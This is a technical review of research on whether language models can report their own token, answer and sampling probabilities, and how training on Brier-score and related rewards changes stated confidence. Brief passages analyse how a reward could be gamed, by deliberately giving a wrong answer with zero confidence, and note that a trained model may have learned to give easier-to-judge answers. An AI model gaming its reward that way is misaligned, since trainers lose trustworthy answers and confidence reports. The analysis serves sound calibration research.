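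Another of their tests does involve probabilities. They used 196 ethical dilemmas with two options, chosen because three language models disagreed about them. Two of those three were also among the models tested. Each tested model reasoned through a dilemma ten times, giving a probability for each option at the end, and the experimenters averaged the results. Separately, without reasoning, the model predicted the probabilities it would give after reasoning. It also gave its immediate view as a baseline.

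GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned probabilities than its immediate views were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later decisions before it reasons. But they measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises confident errors, so less extreme predictions could produce the same result. If the reasoned average is 60% for option A and the immediate view is 95%, the divergence is 0.56. A prediction of 70% reduces it to 0.02, but so does a guess of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the later decision. Comparing the model's predictions with a constant guess of 50% would help separate the two explanations.

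The self-advantage mentioned earlier comes partly from these tests. It was measured by comparing each model with an average of the others, so one of those others could do just as well as the model itself even if their average is lower.

A small training experiment in the same paper suggests where such predictions might come from. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give an arbitrary label as the first or second word of its reply to each of 500 prompts. The model then became better at predicting that word, without being trained on such questions. It could have learned a link between each prompt and its label, and used that link both to reply and to predict its reply, without observing its own processing.

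### Estimating how often a reply will have some feature

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a broader benchmark with nine tasks. The tasks include predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, how likely the model is to answer correctly, and how often its replies would contain a given feature. The experimenters sample the model's replies to get the true values.

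The feature task is the closest to describing an answer distribution. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the probability that its solution to a programming problem would call at least one of a list of built-in functions. It answered 0.92, reasoning that it would almost always use `max()` to track the largest value. Only one of five sampled solutions called such a function. The other four compared values manually, an alternative the model had considered and dismissed as rare. Five samples are few, but if the true rate were 0.92, the chance of at most one solution calling a listed function would be about 1 in 5,000.

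The score for such an estimate is one minus the squared error, here 1 − 0.72², or 0.48. To interpret the scores, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy predictor based only on the model's overall tendencies. The dummy always gives the most common answer on yes-or-no questions and the average on numerical ones. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a dummy that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, and a model with the same accuracy gets a skill of zero. If the features in a set of problems appeared at an average rate of 0.5, the dummy would score 0.91 on the example above, compared with Opus's 0.48.

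Across 18 models, skill was generally above zero but far from perfect, and it didn't simply increase with general ability. Some smaller models were better than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer. A short misleading addition to a school mathematics problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs of GPT-5.5 and all ten runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked, both models predicted that their answer would stay the same. This kind of question is difficult because a model that could recognize the addition as misleading would not be misled by it.

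Zeng and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to make better predictions. They used another language model to propose edits to problems from about 100 datasets, and sampled the target model's replies to measure each edit's effect. They then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that matched the measured effects. Training on a mixture of tasks raised the average skill of all three models on problems from datasets left out of training. Training on one task often helped with others, but unevenly. When they trained models to imitate correct predictions instead, the improvement did not carry over reliably to other kinds of question.

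Zeng and colleagues also had the trained models predict how often an edit would change each other's answers. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. When they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, however, a model had an advantage in predicting itself. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting its own behaviour. A model can learn which edits tend to mislead language models and use that to predict both itself and others.

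## Which probability a self-report should be scored against

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, gets the answer "Canberra", and then asks, "How likely was your answer?" This question has several right answers, and researchers have to choose one before they can score the model's reply.

### One answer, several probabilities

Suppose the model gives three possible first tokens the probabilities 0.6 for "Canberra", 0.3 for "The" and 0.1 for "Sydney". If it starts with "The", it writes "The capital is" and then gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. The probability of answering Canberra in either wording is:

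`P(Canberra) = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87`

At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The first-token probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and Canberra's probability after "The capital is" rises to 0.99. At a temperature of 1 with top-p set to 0.85, the sampler removes Sydney at both steps, so the model always answers Canberra.

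| What "how likely" could mean | Value |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" as the first token | 0.60 |
| "Canberra" as the first token, at temperature 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Canberra in any wording | 0.87 |
| Canberra in any wording, at temperature 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Canberra in any wording, with top-p at 0.85 | 1 |
| Canberra being the capital of Australia | True |

A model that replies "60%" has reported the probability of its first token exactly, but a user deciding whether to trust the answer would find it badly underconfident. A reply of "99%" would suit that user, but it overstates how often the model gives this answer at a temperature of 1.

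### Who uses each probability

The *next-token distribution* is the only one of these quantities that the network computes directly. It doesn't depend on the temperature, which the network normally has no access to, so it is a fair target for testing whether a model can report on its own computation. Song, Hu and Mahowald used log-probabilities from this distribution to score models' judgements of sentence pairs.

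The *sampling distribution* determines what the user sees. It is the relevant one for random choices such as coin flips, but it is a less fair target for a self-report because it depends on the sampler's settings.

The *answer distribution* gives each answer the total probability of all its wordings. SelfReflect and the tests of hedging estimate it from repeated samples. For free-text questions, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a related measure called semantic entropy in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They sampled five answers, had another model group those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities of the strings in each group.

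Five samples give a noisy target. In the Canberra example, all five would name Canberra about half the time (0.87^5), and the estimate would then miss Sydney. The formula also gives each group equal weight. The estimate would be 1.09 if every wording of both answers turned up and 0.14 if only the two Canberra wordings did, while the exact entropy over the two answers is 0.39.

For a model that reasons before answering, the answer distribution averages over the possible reasoning texts. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 after 80% of these texts and 0.40 after the other 20%. The average is again 0.87, but the model never gives Canberra that probability in a single reply. Naphade and colleagues used this kind of target in their test with ethical dilemmas.

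Most studies of calibration score a model's confidence against *the chance that its answer is correct*. This is the only target that depends on facts outside the model and its sampler.

The choice of target can change the conclusion of a study. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks. They compared the stated confidence in each answer with the model's probability for the chosen option, normalized over all the options. The average correlation was 0.135. It was slightly higher in post-trained models than in base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When they scored confidence against correctness instead, post-trained models did much worse than base models, with a calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191. Post-training may therefore have slightly improved the reports as descriptions of the model's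 own probabilities, even though it made them a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

Telling a model in the prompt which probability to report may not help. When Zhang and colleagues told models to base their confidence on their final-layer probabilities, the match between the two did not improve significantly.

### Completions, responses and events

Wagner and Abend argue that what token probabilities mean depends on how developers trained the model and how the user prompts it. They distinguish three ideal distributions.

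A *completion distribution* matches how often each continuation appears in text, which is the aim of pretraining. It can differ from the facts because people don't write down everything they see. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

A *response distribution* gives the answers that would earn the highest score. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 70% likely to be right and another 30%. A model that gives each answer in proportion to these probabilities will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always gives the likelier answer will be right 70% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the likelier answer towards 1, even though that answer still has a 70% chance of being right.

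An *event distribution* gives the chance that something is true or will happen. Wagner and Abend think the sound way to get this distribution from a language model is to have the model state the probabilities in its answer. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best prediction for a single flip is always "heads", but the best answer to a question about the probability of heads is "70%". Rewarding a model for accurate answers to the second question therefore doesn't push it to exaggerate the probability.

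Wagner and Abend argue that researchers have sometimes mistaken a difference between two distributions for a failure of the model. Hu and Levy assumed that a perfect model would give a word the same probability whether it was continuing a sentence or answering a question about the most likely next word. Wagner and Abend reply that the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should match its frequency in text, while a model asked for the most likely next word should answer "are" nearly every time. They object similarly to the hedging tests by Yona and colleagues. A model that always gives the same birth date may be giving its best guess, so its consistency doesn't determine how confident it should sound.

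Wagner and Abend report no experiments, but other results partly test their argument. It explains why a prompted answer would be more extreme than the underlying probability, but not why it would favour a different word, since moving probability to the best guess doesn't change which option comes first. Yet Hu and Levy's models were usually less accurate when prompted, and Song, Hu and Mahowald found that prompting and direct probability measurement often picked different sentences. Those results need another explanation, such as the added difficulty of answering a question.

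The argument explains overconfidence better. Zhang and colleagues found that the option probabilities of post-trained models often clustered near 1, as expected of models trained to give their best guess. But a pure response distribution would give every answer the model chose a probability of 1, so those probabilities couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In Kim and Kang's tests, token confidence after the original prompt separated them fairly well. Real chat models evidently fall somewhere between the ideals, and their token probabilities help predict whether an answer is correct but don't equal the probability that it is.

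Whether the objection to the hedging tests holds depends on what a hedge means. If "I'm sure" means the model would give the same answer again, consistency is the right target. If it means the answer is probably true, Wagner and Abend are right that a gap between the model's stated confidence and its consistency isn't necessarily a fault.

### Where in the reply to read the probability

Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply. This can misidentify the model's answer if the reply starts with something else. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.02, "B" 0.01 and "The" 0.97, and replies that start with "The" nearly always read "The answer is B". The first-token method would count A as the model's choice, with two thirds of the two letters' combined probability, but the written answer is almost always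 B.

*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote. First-token scoring was also more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers were, and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example of this mismatch from Llama 2 and reports that written answers generally scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

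Those models are now old, but Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show that where researchers read the probabilities still matters. They studied systems in which a program acts on an AI model's confident answers and sends the rest to a person. Their model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, had to reply in a fixed format with a short answer and a detailed one. The average token probability of the short answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when they averaged over the whole reply, four fifths of which was formatting and the detailed answer.

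Software can enforce a fixed format by masking, which removes every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If only a quotation mark is allowed at some position, it gets a probability of 1, however low its probability was before masking. Alves and Vermeersch avoided this distortion by running the model again on the finished text without the mask.

Masking can also rule out some ways of phrasing an answer. If the format in the Canberra example allows only a city's name, the sampler can't draw "The", and Canberra's probability becomes 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, which is close to the original 0.87. But if the sentence beginning with "The" had ended in Sydney 90% of the time, the original probability would have been 0.63, and the masked one would still be 0.86. A report that was accurate for free text could therefore be wrong for formatted output, even with the same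 network and question.

Alves and Vermeersch scored several kinds of confidence against correctness. The classifier in the table is a small linear model that they trained on graded answers, with the network's final hidden state as input. The last column gives the share of answers a system could accept while keeping the accepted answers at least 95% accurate.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Answers accepted |
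|---|---|---|---|
| Score the model wrote with its answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Token probability of the short answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

The written score had the lowest calibration error but was useless for this purpose because it took only eight values, most of them close to the model's overall accuracy. A standard rescaling reduced every method's calibration error to 0.02 or less, but rescaling can't change how a method ranks the answers. So even with correctness as the target, the best method depends on how a researcher measures success.

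These results also show how far stated probabilities can be from the ideal that Wagner and Abend recommend. Wagner and Abend accept that current models may state probabilities badly, but argue that better training could fix this. A 2-billion-parameter model is also a weak test of what larger models can do.

### When the question changes the answer

Asking a model for its confidence after it has answered can't change the probabilities that produced the answer. But researchers often ask for an answer and a confidence score in the same prompt, and then the request for a score can affect the answer.

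The evidence is mixed on how much asking for confidence affects a model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request for confidence from their multiple-choice prompts, accuracy didn't change. In post-trained models, none of their measures changed significantly, including those based on the logits. But when Alves and Vermeersch added a confidence score to the required format, accuracy on six unfamiliar sets of questions fell from 65.4% to 60.4%. On the familiar questions, it was 80% with the score and 81% without.

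The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues used questions with a fixed set of options, which leaves less room for the wording of an answer to change. Averages can also stay the same while individual answers move in opposite directions. A researcher can avoid the problem by asking about confidence after the model answers and computing the token probabilities from the text that preceded the answer.

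Asking afterwards doesn't help if the question is about the model's current state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this with ratings of affective states, such as how happy or interested the model was. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. After each reply, they asked the model to rate one of four states from 0 to 9, then removed the question and rating before continuing the conversation. They also trained linear probes to estimate each state from the network's internal vectors.

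The ratings barely tracked the probes' estimates from before the question. A difference of one standard deviation in the estimate went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. For estimates taken at the start of the model's answer, the figure was 0.09 to 0.33. To measure the question's effect, Martorell and Bianchi compared these estimates with ones taken at the same point after an ordinary user message. The question had shifted the estimate by a median of 3.1 standard deviations.

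A question about the length of the previous reply caused an equally large shift, so the models probably didn't shift because they were thinking about their feelings. They may have been preparing to write a digit instead of a conversational reply. The later estimates also come from the same computation that produces the rating, so they may partly reflect the number the model is about to write. That would inflate the later match, but it wouldn't explain why the ratings matched the earlier estimates so poorly.

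Unlike a mood, the probability of "Canberra" at a particular position is fixed once the preceding text is fixed. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma computed an assessment of its answer before it processed the request for a rating, so at least some confidence reports draw on a state from before the request. But the question "How sure are you now?" doesn't specify a position in the text. The same reply could therefore look accurate or inaccurate, depending on whether a researcher measures the network's state before or after the question.

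The wording of a prompt can also change a model's self-report more than it changes the probability the report is supposed to describe. Zhang and colleagues found that putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probabilities of the answer options.

### How exactly anyone can compute the target

Even a fully specified token probability can vary slightly between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, September 2025) explains the cause. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

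The logits for one user's request depend slightly on how busy the server is, because servers process requests from several users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. A common explanation for the variation is that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but work by He and colleagues shows that this isn't the main reason, since the same calculation on the same data gives identical results every time. The logits can also differ between types of processor and versions of the software.

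These differences can affect the text even at a temperature of zero. If the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different replies. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical.

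For a single token, the effect on a self-report would usually be negligible. If rounding changed the relevant gap between logits by 0.01, a probability of 0.600 would become about 0.602, which is too small a change to show up when models state their confidence in steps of five percentage points. But errors can add up over a long reply. If each of 1,000 tokens had an independent error of 0.01 in its log-probability, the total would typically be off by about 0.32, enough to change the probability of the whole reply by more than a third.

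Truncation can also turn a small rounding error into a much larger change in probability. In the Canberra example, "Canberra" and "The" have a combined probability of exactly 0.9. With top-p at 0.9, a rounding error in the last digit determines whether the sampler removes "Sydney" or keeps it with a probability of 0.1. That error depends on the server's load, which isn't part of the text, so no model could predict the outcome from the text alone.

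The table shows what researchers used as the correct value in each type of experiment.

| What the model was asked for or did | What researchers scored it against |
|---|---|
| Say whether its temperature is high or low | The operator's setting |
| Choose the better or likelier of two sentences | The difference between their log-probabilities, before any sampler settings |
| State its confidence in an answer | Whether such answers are right, or the token probability of the answer |
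| Say whether it meant to write a word | Whether an experimenter had supplied the word |
| Detect changes to its reasoning | Whether an experimenter had edited the text |
| Make a random choice | The requested distribution, compared with sampled choices or next-token probabilities |
| Summarise the answers it could give | Repeated samples of its answers |
| Hedge its claims | The share of sampled answers that don't contradict each claim |
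| Predict its view after reasoning | The average of ten probabilities stated after reasoning |
| Estimate how often its replies have some feature | The frequency of that feature in sampled replies |
| Rate its current affective state | A probe's estimate before or after the question |

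## Training models to state their own probabilities

Most of the experiments so far tested models as their developers released them. Training might teach a model to report probabilities better, but the trainer has to choose what the reports should match. Most researchers have trained models to report whether an answer is correct. A few have instead trained them to match the model's success over repeated attempts, its behaviour in another conversation, or the token probabilities themselves.

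### Why a squared penalty rewards truthful numbers

Suppose a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time. The trainer needs a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model states 70%. The *Brier score* has this property. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p and the model states c, the expected penalty is:

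`p(1 − c)^2 + (1 − p)c^2 = p(1 − p) + (c − p)^2`

The model's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. With p at 0.7, the penalties are:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The unsquared difference is not a proper scoring rule, because its expected value is 0.42 for a stated confidence of 0.7 but 0.30 for a stated confidence of 1. Training on it would teach the model to report certainty.

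Training with the Brier score teaches a model to state the chance that its answer is correct, which equals its token probability only if that probability is calibrated. If a model gives a popular misconception a token probability of 0.95, and such answers are right 20% of the time, the Brier score rewards stating 20%, which is useful to a user but misreports the token probability.

The gap between the two numbers depends partly on earlier training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on preferences between replies made its calibration worse.

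Researchers have trained models to state their confidence since at least 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans published *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using measured accuracy as the target. The accuracy was averaged over a group of similar questions, so GPT-3 could learn from the targets which kinds of question it tended to get wrong, but not which individual questions.

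In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues had models predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They also compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions from other models trained for the task. *Looking Inward* describes the results as mixed but generally favourable to self-prediction.

### Scoring every number the model might write

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to a model's whole distribution over confidence statements. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. Li and colleagues read the probability q_i of each number i from 0 to 100, rescale these probabilities to add up to one, and mark the answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The loss is:

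`loss = sum_i q_i (y − i/100)^2`

If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "50" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.70. If the model put all its probability on "50", the loss would be 0.25. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. An ideally trained model would therefore write "70" every time for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, whatever sampler was used.

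The method needs a grade for each answer but doesn't need a correct confidence value. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in about four minutes on four graphics cards, using 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions usually require several steps of reasoning. The model's calibration error on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Qwen2.5 7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42.

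The training improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of answers. Averaged over five datasets, the trained Llama model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.674, barely above the 0.669 for P(True), the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when it judges its own answer. On trivia questions, P(True) was clearly better (0.775 against 0.682). But the average calibration error was 0.108 for the trained model's stated confidence and 0.343 for P(True).

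The trained model also outperformed the original when Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence (average AUROC 0.651 against 0.572), so it had learned more than which digits to write. It did better when it stated its confidence after the answer than before it (0.674 against 0.643), which fits the evidence from Gemma that a model assesses an answer once it has the answer's text.

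### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing, so this reward encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from it:

`reward = correct − (confidence − correct)^2`

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability truthfully, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

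With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, doing this scores 0, which is less than the average score for an answer that has a real chance of being correct and is given with truthful confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, would not prevent the problem. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, would then score about −0.31 on average, so the model would do better by being deliberately wrong.

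Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on versions of HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. The new reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for the ordinary reward. On six other datasets, ordinary training raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before it stated a number. Telling it to skip the analysis raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. For the model with ordinary training, adding the analysis reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

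On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the model trained to report it was a worse guide to which answers were right (AUROC 0.69) than the average token probability of the ordinarily trained model's answers (0.72). On the other datasets, stated confidence did better (0.68 against 0.60).

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's stated confidences behaved like probabilities. Only one of several conflicting answers can be right, so the model's confidences in them should not add up to more than 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets. The later *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same basic reward, which subtracts the Brier score from a reward for correctness, and adds a confidence statement about the reasoning itself.

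### Low confidence that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. The paper proves that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to the probability that the model writes it, so training barely changes the probability of values the model almost never uses. ConfTuner's loss has the same weakness because it weights each number by its current probability, although it computes the average exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

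The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own mark, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, right replies get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The targets still average 0.6, the model's success rate, but the model also learns to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

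Most questions were easy or impossible for the model, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew an equal number of replies for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence in every reply, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct replies, so that it would not learn to imitate mistakes.

The table shows scores before and after training. "Familiar" means unseen questions of the kind used in training, which for Qwen3 8B was mathematics. "New" means questions from other datasets.

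| Training and model | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, new | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Calibration reward, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Calibration reward, Qwen3 8B | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| CalibSFT alone, Qwen3 8B | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
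| CalibSFT, then calibration reward, Qwen3 8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved the results of four other reinforcement learning methods. On its own, it made the model less overconfident on new datasets but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whatever the model had learned about individual mathematics answers did not carry over to those datasets.

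### Teaching Gemma how consistently it answers

In April 2026 the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to report its own consistency, and described the attempt in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before collecting any evaluation data, Cacioli publicly registered a plan:

1. Gemma writes ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 0.7.
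2. The number of right answers sets a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.
3. A filter keeps only questions where Gemma's most common answer is right, so that it doesn't learn wrong answers.
4. Gemma trains on its most common answer to each remaining question, followed by the target.
5. A control copy trains on the same answers, with the targets shuffled between questions.

The plan also fixed the training settings and a decision tree with five possible outcomes, and the results led to "Stop". On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which is close to chance. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and Gemma stated near-maximum confidence for 98.4% of its answers.

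The filter had caused the failure. It removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including every one with a target of 5%. Most of the remaining targets were 95%, so Gemma could do well in training by always writing "95%".

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, leaving the other settings unchanged. This time the AUROC was 0.774, while the control copy with shuffled targets scored 0.501. Cacioli estimates the gain at 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203), although the scores before and after training differ by 0.220. Either way, the improvement is too large to be chance, and the control shows that it didn't come from learning the reply format.

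Gemma had learned to make a yes-or-no judgement more than to estimate a probability. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. Its stated probabilities were therefore about 17 points too low in the first group and about 18 points too high in the second. The training targets explain this, because Gemma had got all ten answers right or all ten wrong on 84.6% of the training questions.

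The trained statements ranked answers better than the entropy of the first answer token, which had an AUROC of 0.701. But a linear classifier reading the middle layer of the original model reached 0.837, so the network already contained more information than Gemma learned to state. Accuracy stayed low at 49.7%, and Cacioli acknowledges that Gemma may partly have learned to give answers that are easier to judge. The result comes from one model and one training run, after the registered plan had failed.

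Cacioli's targets were based on how many of Gemma's answers were right, not how consistent they were, despite the paper's title. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5%, whereas a measure of consistency would be at its maximum. Counting right answers requires an answer key, which also explains why the count itself separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Like the Brier score, these targets trained Gemma to state the chance that its answer was right.

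On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that wasn't in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the trained and untrained models used different answer formats, which needed different grading software. The control copy is a poor check on that rise because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable.

### Predicting one's own replies

*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own replies, whether or not those replies were right. A typical question asked for the second character of a model's reply to some prompt. The model had to answer without writing the reply or any reasoning. Each model trained on 30,000 such examples, and the correct answers came from its own replies at temperature 0.

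After training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, the researchers then trained other models on the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

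The paper also compared the distribution of each model's replies with the distribution it predicted. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. The researchers sampled each model's replies and predictions 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. On lists of animals, the average gap between the two distributions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points when Llama was trained to predict itself, but only to 21.3 when it was trained to predict GPT-4o. The training examples contained only the most likely reply, so they didn't directly show how likely the alternatives were.

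This comes closest to a model reporting its own answer distribution, but Llama never stated a probability. An experimenter has to estimate the probabilities by sampling its predictions many times. *Looking Inward* suggests that a model simulates its reply internally and then works out the reply's second character. If so, its predictions would reflect the spread of its replies even if the model did not represent that spread as a fact about itself.

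The same explanation raises a problem for the comparison between models. Llama's weights already produce Llama's replies, so it can simulate them by doing what it normally does, whereas GPT-4o would have to learn how Llama's replies differ from its own. Training each model to predict the other rules out the possibility that one model is just better at predicting, but not that every model resembles itself more than it resembles a model from another company. The near-twin test that Song and colleagues ran on OLMo models would control for this. If a near-twin predicted Llama as well as Llama did, Llama's advantage would come from similarity.

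Follow-up studies have mostly found that models have no advantage in describing their own behaviour, although these studies also compared models from different companies. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on claims about their own behaviour and about the other's, and the two were equally accurate about each model. The models that Zeng and colleagues trained also showed no consistent advantage.

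The difference may come from the tasks. A model can find the second character of a one-word reply by simulating the reply, but simulating how an edited prompt would change a long answer is harder. *Looking Inward* found the same limit. Its models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character of a story they would write or the length of a reply. GPT-4o predicted whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer slightly more accurately than Llama itself did (76.5% versus 74.5%).

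### Training on token probabilities directly

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained three models to state the token probability of their own multiple-choice answers. They copied a model's reply, replaced the stated confidence in the copy with the token probability, and trained the model to prefer the copy to the original. They used the token probability as the target even when the answer was wrong.

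| Model | Average gap, before → after | Correlation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 → 5.0 points | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 48.9 points | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 → 44.0 points | 0.28 → 0.23 |

The method helped only Gemma. Zhang and colleagues note that Gemma may just have learned to state high numbers more often, since its token probabilities and stated confidence were already mostly between 90% and 100%.

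The training method has two likely weaknesses. A preference between "95%" and "60%" teaches the model which of the two is better, but not how far off another number would be. The target can also go out of date, because Zhang and colleagues measured the token probabilities before training. Training then changed the model's answers, and Llama's accuracy on one science test rose from 47% to 64%.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) addresses the second weakness by computing the targets from the current model as it trains. Geiping argues that out-of-date targets can only teach a model to guess its state from clues in the text. During training, the model answers questions such as what probability it gave to the token after "cat", which continuation was its third choice at that point, or how high the entropy was. Geiping reports that modern models can learn to answer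 several kinds of question about their internal states, including token entropy, without losing other abilities.

Geiping uses "proprioception", ordinarily the sense of where one's body is, to mean accurate reports of internal states that an outside observer can check. The definition doesn't specify how the model arrives at its report, so it covers both using traces in the key-value cache and recomputing the distribution from the text. An outsider could also estimate the distribution's entropy by reading the same text, so an accurate report would not by itself show that the model has privileged access.

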